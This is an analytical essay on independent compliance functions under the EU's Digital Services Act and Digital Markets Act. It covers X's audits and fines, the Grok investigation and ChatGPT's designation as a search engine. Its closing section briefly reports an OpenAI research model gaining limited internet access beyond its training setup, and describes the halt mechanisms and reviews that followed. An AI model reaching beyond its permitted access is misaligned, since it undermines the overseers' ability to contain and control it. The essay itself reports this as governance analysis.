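# Independent compliance functions in EU platform law and their use for AI developers

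## What EU platform law requires of a compliance function

A compliance function is the staff inside a company who monitor whether it obeys a given law and who advise and warn its leadership. Banks have long had such staff. In 2022, two European Union laws extended the idea to the largest online companies. The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, covers illegal content and the risks of online services, and its Article 41 requires a compliance function. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), Regulation (EU) 2022/1925, covers fair and contestable digital markets and has a similar requirement in Article 28. Article 41 will also bind OpenAI from January 2027, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026.

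The Commission, which enforces these duties, can demand documents and inspect offices, but its officials are not present when a product team decides how to rank videos. By the time they investigate, the decision may be a year old and hard to reconstruct. So the law requires the company to have people who monitor it from inside. Recital 99 of the DSA, part of the preamble explaining the lawmakers' reasons, justifies the function by the complexity of the companies' systems and the risks these pose to society.

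The DSA duty applies to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Under the final text from the Council of the EU, the obligations start four months after the Commission notifies the company. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's official database of law, lists the regulation as in force.

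The DMA (EUR-Lex, *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) applies to "gatekeepers", companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes tests of both size and reach. To pass the size test, it must offer the same service in at least three member states and have either €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover for three years or a market value of €75 billion. To pass the reach test, it must have 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, also for three years.

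Fines under the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The DMA's ceiling is 10%, or 20% if the company repeats an infringement within eight years.

### Article 41 of the DSA

Paragraph 1 requires a compliance function that is independent from the company's operational functions (the teams that build, run and sell the service). It must have enough authority, stature and resources to monitor compliance, and access to the management body (the board or its equivalent). The text sets no staffing ratio or minimum budget, and in principle one officer could be the whole function. The company first judges whether, for example, ten people are enough for a service with 100 million users, and then its auditor and the Commission make their own judgements.

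Paragraph 2 requires the management body to ensure that the compliance officers are qualified and that the head of the function is "an independent senior manager with distinct responsibility" for it. The head reports directly to the management body and may warn it about breaches of the DSA or about systemic risks. Nobody may remove the head without the management body's prior approval, so a product chief who disagrees with the head cannot dismiss them alone.

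Paragraph 3 gives the officers six tasks:

- cooperating with the Commission and with the national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator;
- ensuring that the company identifies and properly reports all the risks in Article 34, and takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them;
- organising and supervising the company's side of the yearly external audit, in which an outside firm checks its compliance with the DSA;
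- informing and advising managers and employees about their obligations;
- monitoring compliance with the DSA;
- monitoring any promises the company has made under codes of conduct or crisis protocols.

The second task is by far the widest, because Article 34 covers so many kinds of risk. The article requires the company to assess four categories of "systemic risks" from the design, functioning or use of its service: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. It must keep the supporting documents for three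 years.

Paragraph 4 requires the company to tell both regulators who the head is. The last three paragraphs cover the management body, which must define and oversee the arrangements that keep the function independent, and answer for them. At least once a year it must approve and review the company's strategies for handling the Article 34 risks. It must also give risk management enough time and money and be "actively involved" in the decisions. A board that leaves the whole subject to its compliance head and never discusses it is therefore in breach, even if the head does the job well.

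### Article 28 of the DMA

Much of Article 28 repeats Article 41 almost word for word. Both require a compliance function that is independent from operational functions and has authority and resources. Its head must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the board and cannot be removed without its approval. The articles differ in what the compliance officers do and in what happens if a company has none.

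| | DSA, Article 41 | DMA, Article 28 |
|---|---|---|
| What the head may warn about | Article 34 risks and breaches of the DSA | Risks of breaching the DMA |
| Officers' task on societal risk | Ensure that the company identifies, reports and mitigates it | None |
| Officers' task on external audit | Organise and supervise the company's side | None |
| What the board approves each year | Strategies for handling Article 34 risks | Strategies for complying with the DMA |
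| Who receives the head's name | Commission and national regulator | Commission |
| Highest fine for having no function | 6% of worldwide turnover | 1% of worldwide turnover |

The DMA omits these tasks because its obligations are mostly rules of conduct, such as the ban on combining personal data from different services without the user's consent. Compliance staff can check whether the company followed these rules. The DSA adds an open-ended duty to address harm to society, and someone has to estimate that harm before anyone can judge whether the company has done enough.

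The DMA requires gatekeepers to submit an audited description of how they profile consumers, and it lets the Commission appoint outside auditors to help it monitor a company. But it does not require a yearly audit of all of a gatekeeper's obligations, and Article 28 gives compliance officers no role in the audits that exist.

The DMA caps fines for failing to introduce a compliance function at 1%, compared with ceilings of 10% and 20% for breaches of its main obligations. The DSA sets no lower ceiling for this failure. Its 6% ceiling applies to breaches of the regulation's "relevant provisions", and under Article 75 a non-compliance decision can be based on any provision in Article 41's part of the law. After such a decision, the company must also draw up an action plan and commit to an independent audit of how it carries out the plan.

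The DMA's requirements may apply at a higher level of a company than the DSA's. A gatekeeper under the DMA is an "undertaking", which the law defines to include all the firms in a group under common control, so its management body is most naturally the board at the top of the group. The DSA applies to the "provider" of the service, which in a global group may be a European subsidiary whose directors may have little say over a product designed elsewhere.

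### What "independent" means

Both laws use "independent" in a narrow sense, meaning that the function is independent from operations but remains part of the company. The company hires the officers, pays them and sets their budget. Only the head is protected against removal, and a body within the company can lift that protection. The Commission has no vote on the head's appointment or removal. Neither article gives the head a fixed term, protects the head's pay, or requires the company to explain a departure to the regulator.

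The DSA has much stricter independence rules for the outside firms that perform the yearly audit than for compliance officers. Under Article 37, an auditor must not have sold the company non-audit services on the matters being audited in the previous twelve months, and may not sell it such services for twelve months afterwards. The auditor also may not audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years or take a fee that depends on the result. For compliance officers, the DSA only gives the management body a general duty to prevent conflicts of interest.

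The text also gives the officers no power to stop a product or delay its launch. They can monitor, advise and warn, and their head can take a warning to the management body. The text does not expressly require them to report a breach to the regulator on their own initiative. "Cooperating" with the Commission could be read to include this, though it more naturally means answering when the Commission asks.

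The compliance function can still matter when the board ignores its warnings, provided that its head put them in writing. The Commission can fine a company that broke the law "intentionally or negligently", and a board that received a clear written warning will struggle to plead ignorance. The Commission can also require the company to preserve documents, and its inspectors can examine the records and question staff. This benefit is an inference from how these powers fit together, and it depends on an investigation taking place.

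This is hard to reconcile with the second task in paragraph 3. The officers must *ensure* that the company takes effective measures against the risks, yet they control neither the product nor the money. A demanding reading is that nobody can ensure a result without some power over it, so "sufficient authority" must include a right to hold up a launch. A more modest reading is that the officers ensure that a proper process takes place, and escalate to the board when it does not. The modest reading fits the rest of the law better, because Article 35 places the duty to mitigate on the provider and Article 41 makes the management body accountable for the sound management of systemic risks. But under that reading, the head of compliance still has a stated task that goes beyond what the role can achieve.

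### Where the wording comes from

The DSA's drafters took most of this language from bank law, but applied to compliance what bank law says about risk management. Article 76(5) of *Directive 2013/36/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), adopted after the financial crisis, requires banks to have a *risk management* function that is independent from operational functions and has "sufficient authority, stature, resources and access to the management body". It also includes the independent senior manager, the right to raise concerns and warn, and the approval for removal. Banks have a separate compliance function. A *Response to consultation on revised Guidelines on internal governance under CRD*, available on the European Banking Authority's website, lists a bank's internal control functions as risk management, compliance and internal audit.

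Three changes made on the way matter, and two of them weaken the function.

The first concerns removal, which under the 2013 directive requires approval from the management body "in its supervisory function", meaning the board in its role as overseer of the executives. The DSA and the DMA lack those words, so in a platform company, a board on which executives sit and vote can approve the removal of the person who warned about their plans. Large banks must also have a risk committee made up only of board members with no executive role, but Article 41 has no equivalent.

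The second change explains the problem with "ensure". A bank's risk function must ensure that all material risks are "identified, measured and properly reported", so its duty is limited to providing information about those risks. The same paragraph requires the bank to involve the function actively in its risk strategy and in all material risk decisions. The DSA extends compliance officers' duty to mitigating risks but does not guarantee them a role in the decisions.

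Giving control staff too much say in business decisions may undermine their independence. In a question answered by the EBA (2022), a bank's chief risk officer chaired the committee that approved loans and was personally liable for its decisions. The questioner worried that this made the officer responsible for business decisions and so endangered the function's independence. A compliance head with the final word on launches would face the same problem, since nobody can independently check their own decisions. The EBA started from the premise that Article 76(5) requires both independence from operations and involvement in risk decisions. The DSA could have kept a middle course by involving compliance staff in decisions without giving them control.

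The third change is that the platform laws set firmer rules for the head of the compliance function. The bank directive says the head should report directly to the board "where necessary", and it lets a smaller bank give the role to a senior person who has other duties. The DSA and the DMA require the head to report directly to the board in all cases and to have distinct responsibility for the function.

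The underlying risks also differ. A bank's risk managers look mainly at dangers to the bank, which its board has a strong interest in hearing about. Article 34 covers dangers that the service creates for other people, sometimes through the features that earn its revenue. Yet Article 41 keeps the borrowed wording, referring to risks to which the platform "is or might be exposed" and to warnings where risks "affect or may affect the provider". Read literally, this would let the head of compliance warn the board about harm to teenagers only once it threatened the company. That cannot be the purpose, given Recital 99, but it shows how much the model relies on a board's self-interest. Fines create some of that self-interest. Bank law again goes further, as the 2024 amendment, in the text from the Council of the EU, lets authorities penalise board members and holders of key functions personally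 if national law makes them responsible for a breach.

### The three lines model, and an example

Banks and auditors usually describe the division of labour with the "three lines model". The first line is the operating teams, who create the risks and must manage them day to day. The second is the compliance and risk staff, who set standards and check and challenge the first line's work. The third is internal audit, a separate team that tests whether the controls of the other two work and reports to the board. Article 41 and Article 28 create a second line but do not require a third. The DSA relies on a yearly external audit instead. The compliance officers organise the company's side of that audit, although the auditor must examine compliance with Article 41 and therefore their own function.

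In this invented example, a video platform with 60 million monthly users in the EU wants to change its recommender system, the software that chooses which video comes next. The new version favours videos that keep people watching. In a trial, it raises viewing time by 4% overall, and by 9% after midnight among users under 18.

The product team makes the first assessment. Article 34 lists recommender design among the factors companies must examine, and the trial points to a risk to minors and their well-being. The team must also judge whether the change is likely to have a critical impact, because only then does the law require a risk assessment before launch. Since the team wants to launch, the compliance officers should check its judgement. Here they disagree with the team, insist on a full assessment, and advise the company to keep minors' accounts on the old system.

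The head of product refuses, citing the cost, and proposes a reminder to take a break instead. The head of compliance then warns the management body directly, in writing, that the reminder is probably not an effective measure. The management body hears both sides and decides. If it chooses the reminder, the compliance officers cannot stop the launch, but they can monitor the results and bring them back to the management body.

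If the company has an internal audit team, that team might later test whether the reminder appears when it should and whether anyone acts on it. The external auditor examines the matter at the next yearly audit and gives an opinion: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the company has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out or why it will not. The Commission receives the audit report and can open a case, but by then the new recommender may have been running for most of a year.

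Suppose the company is also a gatekeeper, and the new system turns out to rank the company's own programmes above those of rivals. The DMA restricts such self-preference, and the DMA compliance officers should warn the board about it. But they would have no mandatory risk assessment from before the launch to draw on, and no yearly external audit to catch what they missed.

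## How the function has worked at X, other large platforms and gatekeepers

X, formerly Twitter, is by far the best-documented case of a compliance function at work. Two outside firms have examined the function, and X has published both reports. The Commission has also fined the company and opened a second investigation into it.

### Two audits of X

FTI Consulting wrote the first report, X's *Independent Audit*, which covers the year to 23 August 2024. X had set up its compliance function in 2023 but appointed the current head only in March 2024, the month the audit began. FTI wrote that the function had "experienced challenges in asserting its authority" and needed more influence over the company's decisions. Yet it rated five of Article 41's seven paragraphs "positive" and the other two, 41.2 and 41.7, "positive with comments".

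FTI's detailed pages make these ratings harder to accept. On paragraph 1, FTI wrote that it had been unclear whether the function had sufficient authority, because requests from compliance staff had met "numerous delays from the Business", though it thought the business might still be adapting to new rules. FTI still rated the paragraph positive and made no recommendation. It based its "high level of assurance" on the function's policy documents and on the staff's openness with the auditors. Neither is evidence of authority over other teams, since a department with little authority can also write good policies and cooperate with auditors.

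FTI probably saw the delays first-hand. Compliance officers organise the company's side of the audit, so the auditors could watch them ask colleagues for information and wait. FTI also had to cut back its testing of some advertising and recommender obligations because X's specialists were not available. This is the most useful evidence in either audit about the function's standing, and it seems to have been a by-product of the audit rather than a planned test.

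FTI assessed compliance with paragraph 3, which lists the officers' tasks, by checking whether X had assigned those tasks to someone. X had, so FTI gave a positive rating. But the same audit found that X's measures against systemic risks were ineffective, that its risk assessment was not rigorous enough, and that it had not kept the supporting documents for the required three years. The positive rating makes sense only if assigning officers the duty to "ensure" effective measures is enough to fulfil it.

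FTI's summary for paragraph 6 says X has a process for its board to review risk strategies each year, but its explanation of the rating instead cites evidence that X had sent documents to the Commission after the requested date.

The weakest rating concerns paragraph 7, on the board's active involvement. FTI was satisfied that the board knew about risk management, but could not establish that it took part in the decisions because X had redacted the relevant records. X also gave FTI no evidence about resources. FTI still chose "positive with comments" over "negative", reasoning that "no evidence has been presented to the contrary". An audit is supposed to give reasonable assurance that a company complies, but FTI wrote that it could not do so here.

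In its reply, the *Audit Implementation Report*, X promised that board minutes would record future discussions of risk assessments. It refused to carry out the recommendations on risk mitigation and its advertising archive because the Commission was investigating its compliance with the articles on those subjects and might interpret them differently. X used an investigation into possible breaches as a reason to postpone fixing them, which the law allows.

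The accounting firm BDO carried out the next audit, which covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. In *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report*, BDO rated X "positive" on all seven paragraphs of Article 41. BDO reached these ratings by interviewing people and inspecting documents, whose names X redacted before publication.

| Paragraph of Article 41 | FTI's rating, 2024 | What BDO did before rating it positive, 2025 |
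|---|---|---|
| 1. Independence, authority, resources | Positive | Interviewed compliance staff; read documents on the function's duties, reporting line and structure |
| 2. Head's qualifications and protection | Positive with comments | Asked about the board's assessment of the head and read it |
| 3. Officers' tasks | Positive | Asked who was responsible; read the document assigning the tasks |
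| 4. Telling regulators who the head is | Positive | Read what X sent to both regulators |
| 5. Board's duty to protect independence | Positive | Asked about the governance arrangements and read them |
| 6. Yearly review of risk strategies | Positive | Read evidence of the board's review and approval |
| 7. Board's involvement and resources | Positive with comments | Read evidence of the board's involvement; read a document giving job titles |

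This kind of test would catch a vacant post, a head who reports to the product chief, or a board that never approved a risk strategy. Those failures matter, and a company that expects the test has a reason to avoid them. But the test cannot detect whether anyone listens to the compliance officers. To check that, an auditor would need a list of the officers' warnings and what happened after each, the time other teams took to answer the officers' requests, and examples of launches that were changed or delayed on their advice. BDO reports no such tests for Article 41. It judged resources partly from job titles, which are weak evidence of whether the staff can cope with the work.

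X may have improved between the audits. FTI described a head who reported to the chief executive, while BDO found a direct reporting line to the board of directors, as Article 41 requires. The head had also been in the post longer. However, BDO does not mention the delays that worried FTI, so the better ratings are weak evidence that the function had gained authority.

In the second audit, BDO did not test any of the ten provisions under which the Commission was investigating X, including the main ones on assessing and mitigating systemic risks. So it rated the compliance officers' work on risk as positive without giving an opinion on whether X had assessed or reduced the risks.

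### The €120 million fine

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because the blue checkmark, which X presented as a sign of a verified account, misled users (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The Commission also found that X broke the rules on its public archive of advertisements and on researchers' access to data (European Commission, 2025, *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025*). The decision does not find a breach of Article 41, although the Commission had asked X about its compliance function in October 2023.

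The decision offers a rare check on the auditor's ratings, because FTI had examined the same three obligations.

- On deceptive design, FTI had found X's controls insufficient.
- On the advertising archive, it had given "positive with comments".
- On researchers' access, it had given "positive", having seen no evidence that X turned researchers away on unreasonable grounds.

The Commission found a breach in all three cases. It quoted FTI's criticism of the archive's search tool to support its own finding, so an auditor's comments can matter more than the rating attached to them. If a positive rating is unreliable for a searchable archive, it should carry even less weight for authority, which is harder to observe.

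Compliance staff could have found some of the failures. X made users of the archive wait 200 seconds for a report that its systems could produce in 15 seconds. In November 2023 it published a file of commercial posts that repeated every entry 57 times and was too large to open fully with standard software. Opening the file would have revealed these problems, and the European Commission wrote that X had "clearly failed to perform basic sanity checks".

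Elon Musk, who controls X, announced the new checkmark system in November 2022, nine months before the DSA began to apply to the company. A head of compliance appointed in 2024 would have had to persuade him to reverse a policy he had promoted in public, and the power to warn the board is of limited use in that situation.

The Commission's decision on X does not settle whose board counts as the management body under Article 41, and therefore which board the head of compliance should warn. X argued that only its Irish subsidiary provided the service in the EU. The Commission disagreed and addressed the decision to the subsidiary, two holding companies and Musk personally, reasoning that a subsidiary may merely carry out decisions taken above it. On that view, the "provider" can be a whole group and the person who controls it. Both audits, however, looked at the compliance function of the Irish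 company. A head of compliance could have full access to the directors in Dublin and still be several corporate layers away from the person who decides.

In July 2026, the Commission approved X's plan for correcting the breaches, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Musk is still trying to have the fine overturned, and the United States has announced that it will join him, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports.

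### The Grok investigation

The second investigation is more relevant to AI developers. Grok is a chatbot made by Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask it to alter photographs of real people, and some used it to undress the people shown, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

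The Commission opened its case on 26 January 2026. According to its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the case mainly examines whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features, and whether it carried out a special risk assessment before deploying them and sent it to the Commission. The law requires both steps for features with a critical impact. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* lists the provisions at stake, which concern risk assessment, mitigation and reporting and do not include Article 41. In early December 2026 the case was still open, and the Commission had not found that X skipped the special assessment.

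Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual public risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, and argues that they should have, because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), X's 2026 report acknowledges that AI features make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but mostly treats the danger as coming from images made elsewhere.

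If X did launch the features without the assessment, the compliance officers may have thought that Grok was outside their remit or that it would not have a critical impact. They may also have warned the board and been overruled. The first two would be errors of judgement by the function, while in the third case the function would have done its job and the board would be at fault. No public document shows which explanation is closest to the truth. The corporate structure may have made the officers' work harder. X and xAI became sister companies under one parent in March 2025, so compliance officers in Dublin would have needed information from engineers at a different company.

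It is hard to tell from a company's breaches whether its compliance function works, because nobody observes the same company without one. X's officers may have prevented other breaches that never became public, but it is equally hard to credit them with success. X satisfied its auditor on every paragraph of Article 41 about six months before the Grok scandal. Good ratings for the function therefore do not rule out a serious failure in the area it is supposed to watch.

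### Audit results at other platforms

Auditors across the industry have been fairly generous, and increasingly so. KPMG compared two years of audits and found that the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%. Companies may have fixed problems that the first audits exposed. But the share also depends on how one counts untested obligations, and the second audit of X had ten.

The overall opinions look much worse than these percentages because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Google has objected to this rule, and X's two audits partly support the objection. Both ended in a negative overall opinion, although FTI had found substantial failures and BDO would have given "positive with comments" if not for the provisions it could not test. A reader who saw only the overall opinions would think that nothing had changed. The rule does prevent dozens of easy passes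 from obscuring a serious breach, so it would be better to keep it and report the number and gravity of the negative conclusions beside the overall opinion.

Deloitte found that paragraph 41.6, on the board's yearly review of risk strategies, was among the best-rated obligations. This is unsurprising, because a company can meet the requirement with one well-prepared board meeting, and the minutes give the auditor something definite to inspect.

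The board's review may not improve anything. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, published on 3 December 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect users of Facebook and Instagram from scam advertisements. Meta had identified the risk, yet it "remained largely unchanged" over the company's first four annual risk reports. Meta can still contest the finding. If the finding is confirmed, Meta's board had the chance to review the same unsolved problem every year, and each review could have satisfied an auditor.

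Even when an auditor does object, a platform can refuse to change, as Pornhub did. According to Scott and Jahangir, FTI rated the site non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across the site, arguing that it would push people towards less safe alternatives and threaten adults' privacy. The audit made the disagreement public but did not resolve it. If an outside auditor's published opinion cannot change a company's position on such a question, advice from its own compliance officers is unlikely to do so alone.

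The 2026 reports contain some better signs, though companies had not published all of them by the start of December. Most companies now compare their child protection with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. Snapchat added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks, and Google added unhealthy relationships with chatbots. A compliance function is meant to turn new guidance into internal checks, so it probably contributed to these changes, although the reports do not prove who made them. The reports are also the companies' own accounts and, as Scott and Jahangir point out, do not establish whether users are safe.

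The Commission's other recent cases concern the platforms' services, not their compliance functions. It has fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. It also objects to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender system in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. An innocent explanation is that a regulator with limited staff will address harm before examining how companies organise compliance. As a result, auditors whom the companies choose and pay still determine almost entirely what "sufficient authority" means.

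### Gatekeepers under the DMA

The evidence on gatekeepers is thinner. Article 11 of the DMA requires each gatekeeper to report to the Commission on its compliance and to publish a non-confidential summary, which it must update at least once a year. These reports are the main public source on the staffing of gatekeepers' compliance functions, their reporting lines and the board's reviews. Each gatekeeper writes its own report, and no outside firm has to check its account of the function. The evidence on gatekeepers therefore includes nothing like FTI's remark about delays at X, which came from watching the function at work.

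The Commission knows more than the public because it can read the confidential versions and ask questions. The public cannot tell from a published reporting line whether the head of compliance changed a product's design or only received a copy of it afterwards.

In April 2025 the Commission imposed its first fines under the DMA. It fined Apple €500 million for restricting app developers from steering customers to offers outside its App Store. It fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying a subscription and letting the company combine their personal data for advertising. Neither fine was for failing to maintain a compliance function.

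Both companies had designed the arrangements deliberately, knew that the Commission objected, and defended their reading of the law, so these were not oversights that a more careful compliance team would have caught. A head of compliance could at most have told the board that the company would probably lose, and the board could reasonably have asked its lawyers for a second opinion. A compliance function is better at finding breaches that the company's leaders do not know about than at stopping a strategy they have chosen, particularly when the disputed practice brings in a large share of revenue.

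## ChatGPT's designation and what it requires of OpenAI

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the DSA's strictest tier. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold. The figure rose to 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page. The added duties, including those in Article 41, apply four months after notification. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as January 2027, while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives it as the end of December.

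### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format", so it need not produce a list of links. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that meets the definition (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). Under Recital 119 of the EU's AI Act, which predates the designation, a chatbot that searches websites and combines the results into one answer can be a search engine (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026, *Between search and platform*). OpenAI did not contest the Commission's description, according to *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026).

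The classification is still open to doubt. The DSA regulates "intermediary services", which carry or store information for other people, and divides them into mere conduit, caching and hosting. The law professor Joan Barata, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*, thought that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of these categories. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that search engines are hosting services because they store users' queries to improve and personalise results, and that ChatGPT does the same. Their argument fits the user's prompt better than the answer, which the model generates.

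The Commission could have called ChatGPT a very large online *platform* instead, but platforms distribute what their users upload, and the law largely shields them from liability for it. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the platform label would have implied that a model's output is third-party material, which OpenAI might have welcomed.

### How far the duties reach into the chat

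Many conversations with ChatGPT involve no web search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it searches the web in response to 46% of queries. Stan, relaying a report by Politico, gives an example of how this could limit the DSA's reach. The DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for.

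This narrow reading has some support. Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) points out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. OpenAI could also argue that the designation covers only ChatGPT Search, since its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT Search and the ChatGPT chat interface as separate services. But the Commission's announcement names "ChatGPT" without qualification, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not appear to separate the functions. They add that Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess risks from the service "and its related systems", and that the chat function may be such a system.

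The wider reading is easier to apply because users no longer have to choose a search mode. The software determines when to search, and can switch several times in a single conversation. A compliance officer who could examine only the answers that used the web would learn little about ChatGPT's effect on an election. They would learn even less about its effect on mental well-being, where harm is more likely to build up over a long conversation than to come from one search result. The narrow reading would also let OpenAI reduce what the officers oversee by making the model search less often.

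Neither the Commission nor a court has settled the question, so OpenAI will answer it first, in a risk assessment that its own compliance officers must supervise.

### Which board the head of compliance would warn

The provider appears to be OpenAI Ireland Limited, a subsidiary in Dublin. It publishes the user figures and the DSA transparency reports, and PPC Land reports that the Commission lists it as ChatGPT's main establishment in the EU. On the most natural reading of Article 41, the subsidiary's board of directors is the management body, so the head of compliance would report to that board. The provider must give the head's name to Ireland's national regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

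The compliance officers can do some of their work well from an office in Dublin. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in Europe a week before the designation, and it must now keep a public archive of them. Advertisers supply "context hints" that describe the conversations they want their advertisements to appear beside. Olaizola Rosenblat expects that OpenAI may resist publishing these hints by arguing that the law covers the targeting of groups of people, whereas the hints describe conversations. From there, a compliance officer can read the rule, examine the advertising system and give the board an opinion.

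Decisions about the models themselves are harder for a compliance officer in Dublin to follow. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most severe risks, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. Article 41 does not expressly entitle an officer of the Irish subsidiary to attend the group's meetings or read its advice.

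OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, gives the Irish board a role in the company's plans for complying with the AI Act. It names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the EU provider of OpenAI's most capable models and makes the subsidiary's directors responsible for overseeing systemic risk, as the AI Act defines it, "for EU purposes". Material changes to the framework go to these directors and to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the group's nonprofit. But a board that receives these changes may not see the test results behind a particular launch.

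The officers have the most influence through the special risk assessment that the DSA requires before the launch of any feature likely to have a critical impact. The Irish company cannot carry it out without information from the engineers, so the officers have a legal reason to ask early. They may have to ask often. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that generative AI changes quickly through model updates and new features, and that there is little guidance on how to assess them. If the engineers do not answer, the head of compliance can advise the Irish board to keep the feature out of the EU. The board has the formal power to do so, but its directors would be defying the parent company.

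The Commission might also look beyond OpenAI's Irish company to whoever controls ChatGPT, as it did with X. In that case, a head of compliance who could reach only the Irish directors might not have the access that Article 41 requires.

OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty by letting the head also report to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice, according to the *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that monitors the nonprofit's control of the company.

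OpenAI does not appear to have announced who will head its compliance function. Its DSA help page gives contact points for authorities and users but does not mention the function. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to a Chief Compliance Officer, who may propose changes to the framework, but does not connect that post to Article 41. OpenAI has to give the name only to the regulators, so the post may be filled without a public announcement.

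### What the DSA leaves to other rules

The DSA regulates services that people in the EU use, but much of what worries researchers about frontier AI happens earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally.

| Matter | Would it fall to OpenAI's DSA compliance officers? |
|---|---|
| Illegal content in answers that draw on the web | Yes |
| Effects on minors, elections and mental well-being | Yes, but it is unsettled how far this includes chats without a search |
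| Training of a model | Only where it helps explain a risk of the public service |
| Staff use of a model that OpenAI has not released | No |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as hacking | Only where the public service creates a risk listed in Article 34, such as one to public security |

Vermeulen and Lemoine make the best case for a broad reading of the third row. They argue that Article 34 gives an opportunity to look "under the hood" of ChatGPT even if the chat function falls outside the designation, because the model's design affects the information that users receive. For example, training data can influence which sources ChatGPT cites, and so affect media pluralism, which Article 34 protects. This is persuasive, because assessing the risks of a search answer requires examining the model that generated it. But the argument depends on the model's effects on users of a public service, so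 it would not cover a model that behaves dangerously in the laboratory before anyone in Europe has used it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a capability of this kind. In September 2026 the company concluded under its own *Preparedness Framework* that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The model therefore needed stronger safeguards. A DSA compliance officer might ask whether ChatGPT's users could misuse the capability, but would have no clear basis for asking how OpenAI's staff used the model before its release.

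Election interference is one area where the DSA could add more than OpenAI's own rules do. The *Frontier Governance Framework* counts it as a form of "harmful manipulation", but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may be the best remedy. The DSA requires OpenAI to assess risks to elections now, and an outside firm will have to examine that assessment.

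Vermeulen and Lemoine also think that a gatekeeper designation under the DMA "no longer looks far-fetched", if OpenAI meets the tests. The DMA's list of covered services includes search engines but not generative AI. The legal presumption of gatekeeper status requires three years of user figures, and ChatGPT's search function launched only in October 2024, so an early designation would probably require a market investigation. OpenAI would then need a second compliance function, probably at the top of the group. Its head would be closer to decisions about models than the DSA officer in Dublin is, but would have no mandate on societal risk.

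### OpenAI's own reviews

OpenAI has built internal controls for the stages that the DSA does not reach. It published the current version in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. Before that, a research model had gained limited internet access, and the company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

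The reviews draw on "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power also use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as in those industries is hard.

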